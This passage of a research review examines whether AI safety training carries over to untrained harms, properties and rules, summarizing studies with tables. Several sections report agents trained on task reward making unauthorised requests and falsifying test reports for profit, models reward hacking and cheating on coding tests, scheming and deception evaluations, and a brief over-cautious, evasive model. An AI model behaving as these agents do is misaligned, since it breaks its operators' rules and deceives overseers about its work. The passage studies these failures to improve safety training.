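They then wrote four constitutions, each a list of ten principles. Three follow ethical theories: consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, deontology by duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Under the fourth, called Subordinate, the model should serve goals that humans set. To produce training examples, they had the helpful-only model answer a harmful request, then had a much larger model criticise the answer and rewrite it to follow one of the constitutions. For a request about ruining a co-worker's reputation, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but the reasons differed. For example,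 the consequentialist answer warned of damage to the whole team, while the deontological one appealed to the co-worker's dignity.

The researchers trained every model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples. The broad models' safety examples covered many kinds of harm, while each narrow model's covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Two judge models checked 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the researchers removed. The judges also checked 700 prompts about illegal acts for misinformation and found none.

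The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over five answers to each request. The helpful-only model's answers were harmful 97.6% of the time on chemical and biological requests and 90.7% of the time on misinformation requests.

| Constitution | All requests: broad | All requests: harassment only | All requests: illegal only | Chemical and biological: broad | Chemical and biological: harassment only | Misinformation: broad | Misinformation: illegal only |
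|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 44.3 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 36.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 31.9 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 10.5 | 44.3 | 24.1 | 28.9 |

Every narrow model was far safer than the helpful-only model, even on the category left out of its training. Training on harassment alone achieved 60% to 78% of the reduction in chemical and biological harm that broad training achieved with the same number of examples. Training on illegal acts alone achieved 78% to 93% of broad training's reduction in misinformation.

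The study has no matched control, but it's hard to see how training without the safety signal could account for drops this large. *Safety Offset Learning* found that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to weaken safety if it changes it at all. A bigger limitation is that the model already gave harmful answers 92% of the time, so it could get only 8 points worse. The experiment could therefore reveal transfer but hardly any compensatory failure.

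Averaging the four constitutions shows how far the safety spread:

| Category of request | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harmful content | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Illegal activities | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| Cybercrime | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Chemical and biological | 10% | 39% | 9% |

Both kinds of narrow model did worst on the category left out of their training. The filter removed almost nothing, so the more likely reason is that the researchers chose pairs of categories with very different subject matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly reports that bad behaviour fades as prompts get further from the training data, with distance measured using the model's internal activity.

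The 9% in the bottom row may overstate transfer. Training on illegal acts protected against chemical and biological harm as well as broad training did, but the researchers screened the illegal-acts data only for misinformation, so it may have included requests about drugs or weapons. The categories also overlap in meaning. One of the chemical and biological test prompts asks where to buy party drugs, which is also a request about an illegal act. The clean tests are therefore the two the researchers designed, from harassment to chemical and biological harm and from illegal acts to misinformation.

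### How the ranking of constitutions changed

After broad training, the Virtuous model was the safest overall, the Deontological and Consequentialist models were statistically indistinguishable, and the Subordinate model was the least safe. After training on harassment alone, the Consequentialist model was the safest. Its harm rate on chemical and biological requests went from the highest of the four to the lowest.

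It didn't transfer best in general, though. After training on illegal acts, the overall order was the same as after broad training. On misinformation, the Consequentialist model was within about 2 points of the two best models after broad training, but 9 to 11 points behind them after training on illegal acts. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how well a constitution's effects extend beyond the training cases, rather than choosing a constitution only by its results on familiar requests.

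The changes in ranking are less certain than the transfer itself. In their significance tests, the researchers treated the five answers to each request as independent observations. On that basis, the Consequentialist model's overall lead of 3.5 points over the Virtuous model after harassment training is about 2.1 standard errors. If the five answers always agreed, the lead would be only about one standard error. The true figure is between the two. The researchers also trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the ranking would vary between training runs.

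### Could refusal explain the transfer?

Refusal suits almost any harmful request, so a model could learn from harassment examples to decline whatever sounds harmful, including requests about nerve agents, without learning anything specific to nerve agents. The judge in this study counted refusals, warnings and redirections as safe. The study included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so we don't know how many of those the narrow models would have refused.

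Other evidence makes this explanation plausible. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied models' answers to harmful prompts using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden causes behind many correlated results. One factor dominated, and the paper concludes that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism.

If a model refuses to help with a chemical weapon, the harm rate falls whatever the model learned, so this still counts as transfer. But it can extend only to properties that a refusal satisfies. A purchasing agent that leaks customer data while filling a legitimate order has received no harmful request to refuse, so we can infer little about such agents from results on chatbots that learned to decline.

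Del Pinal and colleagues found that the models learned more than refusal. They asked each model whether it agreed with 360 statements about ethics, none of which resembled the training prompts. The helpful-only model agreed with 61% of the utilitarian statements and 63% of the deontological ones. After training on consequentialist answers about harassment, agreement was 84% for utilitarian statements and 32% for deontological ones. After training on deontological answers to the same prompts, it was 35% and 96%. Learning only to decline harmful requests would not produce these opposite shifts.

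However, the training answers stated their reasons in words, such as the claim that everyone has "inviolable dignity", and a model could pick up this vocabulary without its reasons playing any part in what it refuses. The Virtuous models suggest that the two effects can come apart. Broad training with that constitution produced the lowest harm rate of all but slightly reduced agreement with virtue ethics, from 93% to 90%. (At 93%, there was little room for an increase.)

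The study's only hint of excessive caution comes from the same test. The broad Subordinate model took no clear position on 58% to 73% of the statements, depending on the theory, compared with at most 11% for the helpful-only model. Although it was the most evasive on harmless questions, it was also the least safe of the broad models.

Research on emergent misalignment has the same problem in reverse, because a model that has only stopped refusing can look broadly misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates the loss of refusals from broad misalignment by pairing each harmful fine-tuning dataset with a matched harmless one and reporting refusals, coherence and capability alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour. The same design would work for studying emergent alignment.

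### Rewarding beneficial traits

A larger OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that design. It used reinforcement learning to reward 15 "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness, willingness to accept correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and gave each conversation its own criteria for a good answer.

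In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would mean installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. Responses earn credit for proposing the lowest-risk workable plan, giving concrete conditions for aborting the update and stating the remaining risk plainly.

These conversations made up 5% of the training mix, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. The control started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard data. The trait-trained model averaged 0.607 on new conversations testing seven of the traits, and the control averaged 0.406. Training had rewarded all seven, so this result shows only that the training worked.

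The researchers then compared the models on 53 other evaluations of deception, reward hacking, health advice and related behaviour. (Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated.)

| Result for the trait-trained model, compared with the control | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Better | 44 of 53 |
| Significantly better, after correction for multiple tests | 30 of 53 |
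| Significantly worse, after the same correction | 3 of 53 |

The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the three evaluations where performance got significantly worse. These declines are the study's best candidates for compensatory failure, but their importance depends on what the evaluations measure. A small decline in a test of unnecessary caution would matter much less than a decline in a test of sabotage. If the correction used the usual 5% threshold, fewer than two of the 33 significant results should be false positives on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all three declines.

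Another control model was trained on the same 5% of conversations, but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It was not significantly better than the original control on any of 10 representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model was significantly better on seven. The improvement therefore came from the reward criteria rather than from exposure to difficult conversations.

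This result contrasts with the rubric experiments, in which rewarding listed criteria often made other qualities worse. The trait criteria reward restraint as well as content, and they applied to only a twentieth of the training mix. Either difference might explain the contrast, but no experiment has tested them separately. The trait-trained model's higher HealthBench scores don't rule out a similar decline in other qualities, because Mahmoud and colleagues' policy also improved on that test.

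### How much of the gain came from refusals?

The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the control. In everyday conversations, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. To measure the difference without refusals, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

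Seven of those 20 evaluations measure the trained traits themselves, with an average gain of 0.20. The average gain on the other 13 is about 0.06, and it is very uneven:

| Evaluation | Refusals, control | Refusals, trait-trained | Change in score when neither model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
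| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

The claim that the gains survive without refusals holds for some properties but not others. Refusal can't explain the improvement in coding, where the model cheated less even though it also refused less. For scheming and deceptive reasoning, the improvement disappears when refusals are excluded. That doesn't prove refusals caused it, because the control may already have behaved well on the prompts that neither model refused.

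The trained model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts from real ChatGPT traffic or other production data, which look less like tests. The model improved on 14 of these 16, and its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of the improvement therefore extends to realistic use, but the average across all 53 evaluations overstates how much.

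The trait-trained model scored 7.1 points higher on a software-engineering benchmark and 4.7 points higher on a test of graduate-level science, so loss of capability doesn't explain its better alignment scores either. Some of those scores may instead have risen because the model became more capable in general.

The evidence on whether trait training also helps a model resist attack is mixed in quality. When Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted the models to give bad medical advice, the control's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test then fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. But that comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the difference might come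 from reinforcement learning in general, as they acknowledge.

### A new domain or a new property?

The researchers regard a run limited to health as their clearest evidence of transfer. They replaced 5% of the standard data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour, then tested the model outside health. It beat the control on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, with an average gain of 11.3 points. It did significantly worse on one evaluation, which the researchers again don't name.

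| Evaluation (higher is better) | Control | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's values and goals | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

In the reverse test, the researchers removed health and science from the trait conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

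These two runs provide strong evidence that the training carries over to new domains. It is less clear whether it carries over to new properties, because the rewarded traits overlap with what the evaluations measure. For example, the trait "constraint-honest pragmatism" means pursuing the real goal "without quietly breaking the rules, methods, or authority boundaries", which is close to a definition of not reward hacking. The training also rewards willingness to accept correction and preserve oversight, which is close to the opposite of scheming. In one of the truthfulness conversations about health, the user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and the criteria reward a clear retraction. If a model learns this and then makes fewer false claims about code, it has extended honesty to a new subject rather than acquired an untrained property.

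Jagadeesh and colleagues recognise the overlap. They suggest that a coding test and a truthfulness test may both depend on a general tendency towards honesty. This is part of their hypothesis, since training on a few broad traits could then improve many behaviours. They may well be right, and that would be useful to developers. But whether a property counts as untrained then depends on how finely one divides properties. If honesty is one property, the deception tests measure a trained property in a new setting, whereas if honesty about medical sources and honesty about test results are separate properties, safety transferred from one to the other.

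Some of the 19 evaluations measure the same property. Of the eight that Jagadeesh and colleagues plot for the health-only run, three measure reward hacking in code. A cleaner test of transfer to new properties would remove truthfulness and every other honesty criterion from the reward, keep the criteria about caution and fairness, and then run the deception tests. The comparison with a helpfulness reward on the same conversations shows that this control is practical.

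### Do models' safety scores rise and fall together?

Before training anything, Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether different alignment evaluations measure something in common. They collected scores for 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and calculated how similarly each pair of evaluations ranked the models. The average correlation was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, the average usually fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the relationship is weak but probably not due to chance.

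They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation. With so few models, even unrelated scores would produce a sizeable first component, and in the shuffled data it usually accounted for 15.3% to 20.8%.

Together, the two figures suggest something narrower than a general alignment factor. With an average correlation of 0.107, a component that weighted all 33 evaluations equally would account for only about 13% of the variation. The actual component accounts for 28.2%, so it must weight some evaluations much more than others, and it may count a few in the opposite direction. Even two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly with each other.

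A correlation of 0.107 means that a model's rank on one evaluation is a very weak predictor of its rank on another picked at random. Some pairs correlate much more strongly. The combined trait score correlated at 0.84 with DeceptionBench, a test of deception, and at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy.

None of these correlations measures how training on one kind of harm affects another. Two scores may rise together across successive models because developers trained for both, even if training for one alone would leave the other unchanged. Scores can also be uncorrelated across existing models and still respond to the same new training. The improvement on 44 of 53 evaluations, despite an average correlation near 0.1, is a reason not to use such correlations to predict transfer.

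The choice of models and tests also affects the answer. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine companies on 37 behaviours and did find a strong general factor. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation as the main exception. Their models varied much more in overall quality than OpenAI's 13, which all came from one company, and had average scores from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5. They also used the same judge model to score every behaviour, while OpenAI's evaluations used many formats and grading methods. Both differences would tend to raise the correlations in Petrova and Burden's results.

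### Training on one value at a time

To get causal evidence rather than correlations, researchers can train on each property separately and record the effects on all the properties in a transfer matrix. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. They trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, and measured how training on each of 49 values affected adherence to 66 values. They did this with both preference training and imitation of good answers.

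Each test scenario offers two actions, one favoured by each of two conflicting values. If a is the original model's score for a value and a′ is the score after training on another value, the effect is:

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model originally follows a value in 60% of scenarios. If that rises to 80%, the gap to 100% has halved, so G is 0.5. If it falls to 30%, the original adherence has halved, so G is −0.5.

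Every scenario sets two values against each other, so choosing the action that supports one usually means giving up the other. The scores therefore can't all rise together, and this design couldn't detect an improvement as general as the one OpenAI reports. It is better suited to showing which values' scores rise or fall together. G is also measured against the model before value training, so it includes any effects of additional training that are unrelated to the value.

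Liu and colleagues then tested whether they could predict the matrix beforehand. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely correlated with the measured effects (0.05). Measures based on the model's internal activity while it applied the values had a correlation of 0.45. Del Pinal and colleagues chose harassment and chemical weapons as a distant pair based on meaning, but two categories that seem unrelated in meaning may still be closely linked in a model's behaviour.

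The harmful side effects of training on one value can be just as hard to predict. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give problematic advice. A developer training for empathy would have little reason to test for either.

The matrices also provide evidence about the covariance rule's prediction that small effects should be symmetric. Liu and colleagues compared each matrix with a symmetric version of itself and found an average correlation of 0.89. This figure overstates the symmetry, because a matrix always resembles its own symmetric version. If they made that version by averaging each entry with its mirror image, even unrelated mirror entries would give about 0.71, and 0.89 implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the effect of training for value A on value B and the effect of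 training for B on A. So if training for honesty improves fairness, that is some evidence that training for fairness would improve honesty, but developers would still need to test both directions.

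## Does an agent's compliance carry over to new tasks and rules?

A chatbot can satisfy many safety properties by refusing a request, but an agent usually has to finish a task while following rules about how to do it. After training, it may have to follow a familiar rule in a new task, or a rule that its training didn't cover. Experiments on both have given mixed results, partly because researchers compare the trained agent with different baselines.

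### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

Shen built tasks in which reward conflicts with rules that the instructions always state. In the API task, the agent does the computing jobs mentioned earlier with a limited number of outside requests, and its reward is the value of the finished work. The tools don't enforce the limit, so requests beyond it still produce real work. Allocation works similarly, with a cap on resources spent over several periods. In Validation, the agent repairs software and publishes test results, and it can raise its score by changing the tests or submitting an outdated report.

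Shen kept a task only if it met two conditions. An agent must be able to reach the basic goal without breaking a rule, and some violation must earn more than every compliant strategy. To confirm the first condition, Shen runs one compliant solution through the agent's own tools. The second takes more work because it concerns all compliant strategies at once. Let V_c be the highest reward that any of them can earn. Where an exact search is impractical, Shen calculates an upper bound U on V_c by solving an easier version of the task, such as one that keeps the deadline and the total allowance but ignores the order in which jobs must run. Shen then runs a solution s that breaks a rule and checks that

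V_c ≤ U < V(s)

In one billing workflow, for example, the best compliant strategy earns 0.87, while one that makes unauthorised requests and uses outdated evidence earns 0.91. Shen uses the term "certified profitable violation" for cases where a trained agent breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant strategy could.

Safety training subtracts a penalty λ from the task reward if the agent's history contains any violation, even one that the agent later repaired. If V_s is the highest reward available with a violation, compliance is the best strategy exactly when

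λ > V_s − V_c

In the three-route example, this gap was 4. Shen set λ to 1 on tasks with reported rewards between 0 and 1. The penalty applied to every rule in the instructions, so the agent couldn't avoid it by breaking a different stated rule instead. Shen did not measure harms that the instructions left out.

The starting model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The table shows each model's results over 48 attempts at API tasks with a restricted allowance.

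| | Starting model | Trained on task reward only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Certified profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Verified work, from 0 to 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

After task-only training, the agent got more work done, largely by making requests it had no permission to make. The penalty removed most violations, but the agent no longer did the extra work. The safety-trained agent still made more requests when more were allowed. In one pair of tasks that differed only in the allowance, it stopped at 9 requests under the lower limit and used 17 under the higher one, where it finished all the work.

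An agent can learn to violate rules for profit even when reward and rules conflict in only a minority of its training tasks. Shen trained one agent on a mixture with 25% conflict tasks and another on conflict tasks alone. After the same amount of training, the agent trained on the mixture committed certified profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted API attempts, compared with 81.3% for the other. The smaller share of conflict tasks only delayed the violations, however. With continued training, the first agent's rate rose to 97.9% after 128 updates.

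Adding the penalty after an agent has learned the shortcut helps much less. On API tasks, an agent that received the penalty late still broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for one that continued without it.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found a similar contrast in simulated customer-service and system-administration jobs. Agents trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every attempt, whereas a penalty for each violation brought the rate close to zero. Their full method also rewarded compliant steps and began with a few compliant demonstrations. When agents were trained with the penalty but no reward for success, they stopped completing tasks in every training run. Li and Shi tested the agents on new instances of the jobs, but under the same rules as in training.

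### New rules and two baselines

Shen first tested transfer by changing the task but keeping the rule. On 24 new API tasks, with new allowances and a second wording of the instructions, the safety-trained agent committed one certified profitable violation in 288 restricted attempts. The starting model committed 10 and the task-only agent 135.

Other tests changed the rule. In one, each account had its own allowance, instead of the single allowance for the whole job used in training. In another, an agent trained only on Validation, where the rule is about valid evidence, was tested on Allocation, where the rule is about spending. In a third, an agent trained on resource limits had to follow rules about evidence. It had to publish a finished product, but the owner changed the validation rule or the terms of approval during the job, which invalidated earlier reports and approvals. In the hardest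 version, permission to use an outside vendor also changed.

The table gives the share of attempts with any violation. "Resource tasks" are API and Allocation together.

| Safety training | Test | Starting model | Task-only agent | Safety-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource tasks | Separate allowance for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Validation | New Allocation tasks | 63% | 74% | 63% |
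| Resource tasks | Changing evidence | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Resource tasks | Changing evidence and vendor permission | 58% | 55% | 44% |

The task-only agent is the matched control, so by the definition used here safety transferred in all four tests. The transfer from Validation to Allocation looks weaker when the safety-trained agent is compared with the starting model instead. The safety-trained agent had a clean record on Validation, but on Allocation it committed certified profitable violations in 27.4% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for the task-only agent and 32.3% for the starting model. Counting every violation, it did no better than the starting model, as each had 39 violations in 62 attempts. Safety training on Validation mainly prevented the rise in violations that task-only training would have caused elsewhere.

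The changing-evidence result is stronger because the safety-trained agent beat both baselines. It completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the task-only agent and 67.2% for the starting model, and all three did the full amount of useful work. In a related case, an owner changed the validation rule and replaced an approval after the product was finished. The task-only agent published with the old approval, while the safety-trained agent renewed both the report and the approval before publishing.

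Bad habits can also spread to new tasks, which is why the task-only agent is often worse than the starting model. After training only on resource limits, it became more careless about evidence. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar spread in programming, where models that had learned to cheat also cheated on HumanEval problems and, less often, on the harder LeetCode problems.

Safety training may transfer less when violations earn more reward. In the changing-evidence tasks, Shen could certify only 6 of the task-only agent's 30 violations as profitable, and safety training reduced violations by 77%. With vendor permissions added, 20 of 35 violations were profitable and the reduction was 20%. On Allocation, 28 of 46 were profitable and the reduction was 15%. Three tests with different rules and training can't establish the pattern, but it is plausible because renewing a report takes only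 a little care, whereas staying within a spending cap means giving up reward.

Compliance also depends on how a task is described. Shen rewrote the changing-evidence tasks for four settings, changing the wording and tool names but keeping the same computations and rules. The safety-trained agent finished without a violation in 88% of attempts in warehouse operations, 83% in both finance and manufacturing, and only 46% in public services. It still beat both baselines in all four settings.

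Each comparison uses only one trained agent of each kind. On the original Allocation tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in all violations between the safety-trained and task-only agents runs from −35 to −2 percentage points. This interval does not account for variation between training runs.

### Rules compiled into a program

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used a different training method to test whether compliance carries over to a new set of rules. A program called a gate checks each of the agent's tool calls against a written policy. Yu used the gate's verdicts to pair the agent's own attempts, matching a successful, compliant one with one that contained a forbidden call, and trained the agent to prefer the compliant one. The agent, Qwen3-8B, faced prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

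After training on banking and travel tasks, the agent moved to office tasks with their own four rules. The share of attempts with a violation fell from 34.8% in the starting model to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of an agent that had also trained on office tasks. Most of the improvement came from tools that the office tasks share with the travel tasks:

| Violation in office tasks | Tool also in training? | Starting model | Trained on banking and travel |
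|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a forbidden calendar event | Yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Sending a forbidden email | Yes | 16.1% | 0% |
| Deleting an email without permission | No | 2.6% | 0% |
| Deleting a file without permission | No | 3.9% | 8.3% |

The increase in file deletions may be a compensatory failure, but it amounts to only about seven attempts in roughly 155, from one training run. The transfer test also lacks a matched control. Yu ran one for the main experiment, which tested new tasks from the three trained areas. An agent that learned from failures without violations still broke a rule in 31.9% of attempts, compared with 10.3% when the gate chose the bad examples. The gate's verdicts therefore caused the lower violation rate in that experiment, and probably contributed to the transfer.

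Two other features make the transfer result hard to interpret. The tests included attacks, so they measure resistance to attack along with ordinary compliance. The two sets of rules also share a core rule against acting on a target the user hasn't named. Yu attributes the transfer to this shared rule and does not claim that the agent learned to follow policies in general.

Some of the improvement in Yu's main experiment came from the agent avoiding certain actions. The trained agent made 2.2 permitted payments per 100 banking attempts, down from 24.4, and it no longer completed any of the travel tasks that required creating a calendar event. In the office transfer test, however, task success rose from 34.8% to 42.9%, so the agent had not simply stopped doing tasks.

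Compliance can also extend to procedures unrelated to safety. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 short exercises and based half of the reward on following the required sequence of tool calls. On procedures left out of training, compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 38. Skipping a step in these exercises tends to produce a wrong answer, so the agent has little to gain from a violation.

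### Why a safe policy can be harder to learn

Even when the rules stay the same, safe behaviour often fails to carry over to new cases. For example, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) found that simulated diabetes controllers that met their safety limits in training often broke them on unseen patients.

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) propose that safety fails to carry over to new tasks partly because of the nature of safety itself. They distinguish risk avoidance, which means staying out of banned situations, from risk handling, which means coping with trouble such as a gust of wind. They train one student to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate an "unsafe" teacher that does the same tasks but ignores safety. They then compare how far each student's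 actions depart from its teacher's on tasks that neither student has seen.

Their theory uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. If the constant is 5, changing the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.5. A function with a large constant can change sharply between two training examples, so it is generally harder to learn.

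The theory covers a simple kind of machine:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

Here x is the machine's deviation from its target, u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. The reward at each step is −(xᵀQx + uᵀRu), which penalizes deviation and effort. The matrix Q defines the task because it determines which deviations matter. The best controller has the form u = K(Q) x, so learning to perform many tasks means learning the map from Q to K. The ordinary map, K_unsafe, does best on average when disturbances are random. The safe map, K_safe, does best against the worst disturbance of limited total size.

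Theorem 1 states that, under certain conditions on the matrices,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4 ‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant, ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the matrices' extreme directions line up. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the factor is about 4.9 when ‖A‖ = 0.05 but only 0.8 when ‖A‖ = 0.3. In the second case, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe map is more sensitive than the ordinary one. Slutzky and colleagues did find it more sensitive throughout their simulations, including those that broke the theorem's conditions.

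A one-dimensional machine shows why the difference arises. Let A = 0.1 and B = D = R = 1, and let the action be −k times the deviation. Raising the task number Q from 0.02 to 0.05 raises the best ordinary k from 0.002 to 0.005 and the best safe k from 0.022 to 0.056. The safe controller is about 12 times as sensitive to the task. Correction does little for the ordinary controller because random disturbances push in both directions and 90% of any deviation disappears by the next step. Correction is worthwhile for the safe controller because it has to handle a disturbance that keeps pushing the same way.

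This also explains how the factor in the theorem can become arbitrarily large. As ‖A‖ shrinks, the ordinary controller does less and its Lipschitz constant approaches zero, while the theorem's lower bound for the safe controller does not grow. A huge ratio may therefore mean that the ordinary problem has become trivial rather than that the safe one has become extremely hard.

The Lipschitz constant also measures only the steepest part of a map. In the one-dimensional example, the safe k stops rising once Q reaches 0.09. Between there and 1, the largest allowed value, the same safe controller is right for every task, while the ordinary controller keeps changing. The safe map could be easier to learn over most of that range. The theorem thus shows one way safety can be harder to generalise, but experiments are needed to measure how large the problem is in practice.

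### Drones and customer records

In the first of two experiments outside the theory, a simulated four-rotor drone learned to fly to 30 target positions and then flew to 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against a force of up to 20% of the drone's weight. In the second experiment, a language model with 1 billion parameters learned to create and update records in customer-relations software. It trained on 24 types of task and was tested on 6 others. The safe teacher, GPT-5.2, followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly 10 digits.

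| Student and teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, teacher ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, teacher avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter, teacher handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records, teacher ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records, teacher follows the safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The quadcopter errors are squared differences from the teacher's action, relative to its size, in units of 0.01%, so an error of 144.7 means about 1.4%. For customer records, the error is the share of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

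In both experiments, students learned the seen tasks about equally well from either teacher, but students of safe teachers made more errors on new tasks. For the quadcopter, the errors were six to eight times as large. Slutzky and colleagues kept only training runs in which the quadcopter students had fitted their teachers closely, which makes the comparison fairer in that respect.

However, departing from a teacher isn't the same as being unsafe. A drone can take a slightly different path and still avoid every forbidden cube, or copy its teacher almost perfectly and enter one. The results don't include how often the drones entered a forbidden cube or how often the language model broke a rule.

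For customer records, exact matching may exaggerate the difference. The safe teacher's warnings are free text, so exact matching counts a student's correct warning as an error if the wording differs. Of the safe teacher's 2,673 actions, 324 (about 12%) were added to follow the rules, so mismatched warnings could account for much or all of the 9-point increase on new tasks. Checking whether each necessary warning appeared at the right moment would settle this, and the researchers already had programs that could check it.

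Both experiments and the theorem keep the safety rules fixed and change only the task. In the theorem, safety always means protection against the worst disturbance, and only Q varies. These results bear on whether a trained property holds in new tasks. They don't show whether training a drone to avoid cubes would make it better or worse at handling wind, since no student was trained on one kind of safety and tested on the other.

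They don't contradict Shen's results either. A function that is harder to learn may still be learnable. Shen also counted violations, which an agent can avoid in many different ways, whereas imitation error counts every departure from one particular way of complying. And the theory covers only imitation, as Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge, while Shen's agents learned from their own attempts.

### Does it help to state the rule?

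The two studies also differ in that Shen's agents could read the rules. In the customer-records experiment, the teacher's instructions included the safety rules, but the student saw only the teacher's actions and had to work out the rules from them. The quadcopter student likewise received its own position and motion and the target's position, but not the cubes' positions.

Reading the rules can't by itself explain why the penalty worked in Shen's experiments, because the task-only agents read the same rules and broke them in most attempts. Other studies also find that knowing a rule is not enough. In *ICLWorld* (2026), a user gives an agent a rule to follow while operating a computer or a robot. GPT-6 Astra answered at least 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but agents in general identified the rule and then failed to carry it out in 53–69% of cases. (These are rules for doing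 a task, so some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill.)

A stated rule could still make transfer easier. The penalty may teach an agent to find the limits in its instructions and plan within them, a habit that would also work for limits it has never seen. The test with separate allowances for each account fits this explanation. So does *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), in which training on safety policies written into a model's instructions also improved its handling of unseen policies. By contrast, GPT-4o followed such policies poorly after researchers removed its safety training, although its score on a general test of following instructions barely changed.

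The agent that moved from Validation to Allocation could read the spending cap but broke it as often as the starting model did. The public-services tasks also stated their rules. If safety training teaches a general habit of obeying written rules, that habit is fragile, at least in a model of this size.

The two studies also differ in their models, training methods and measures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of stating the rules. A direct test would train four groups of agents, with or without the rules in their instructions and with or without the penalty, and then give them new tasks and new rules. Neither study removed the rules from one group while keeping everything else the same.

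The answer affects what counts as an untrained property. If Shen's agents learned to obey whatever rules they read, the trained property was obedience to written rules, and obeying a new spending cap is another case of that property. The purchasing agent would also protect the customer list if its instructions required this. The same would apply to simulated robots that receive a constraint as text. None of these experiments tests what an agent does about a harm that neither its training nor its instructions mention.

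## What inside a model decides which safety properties change together?

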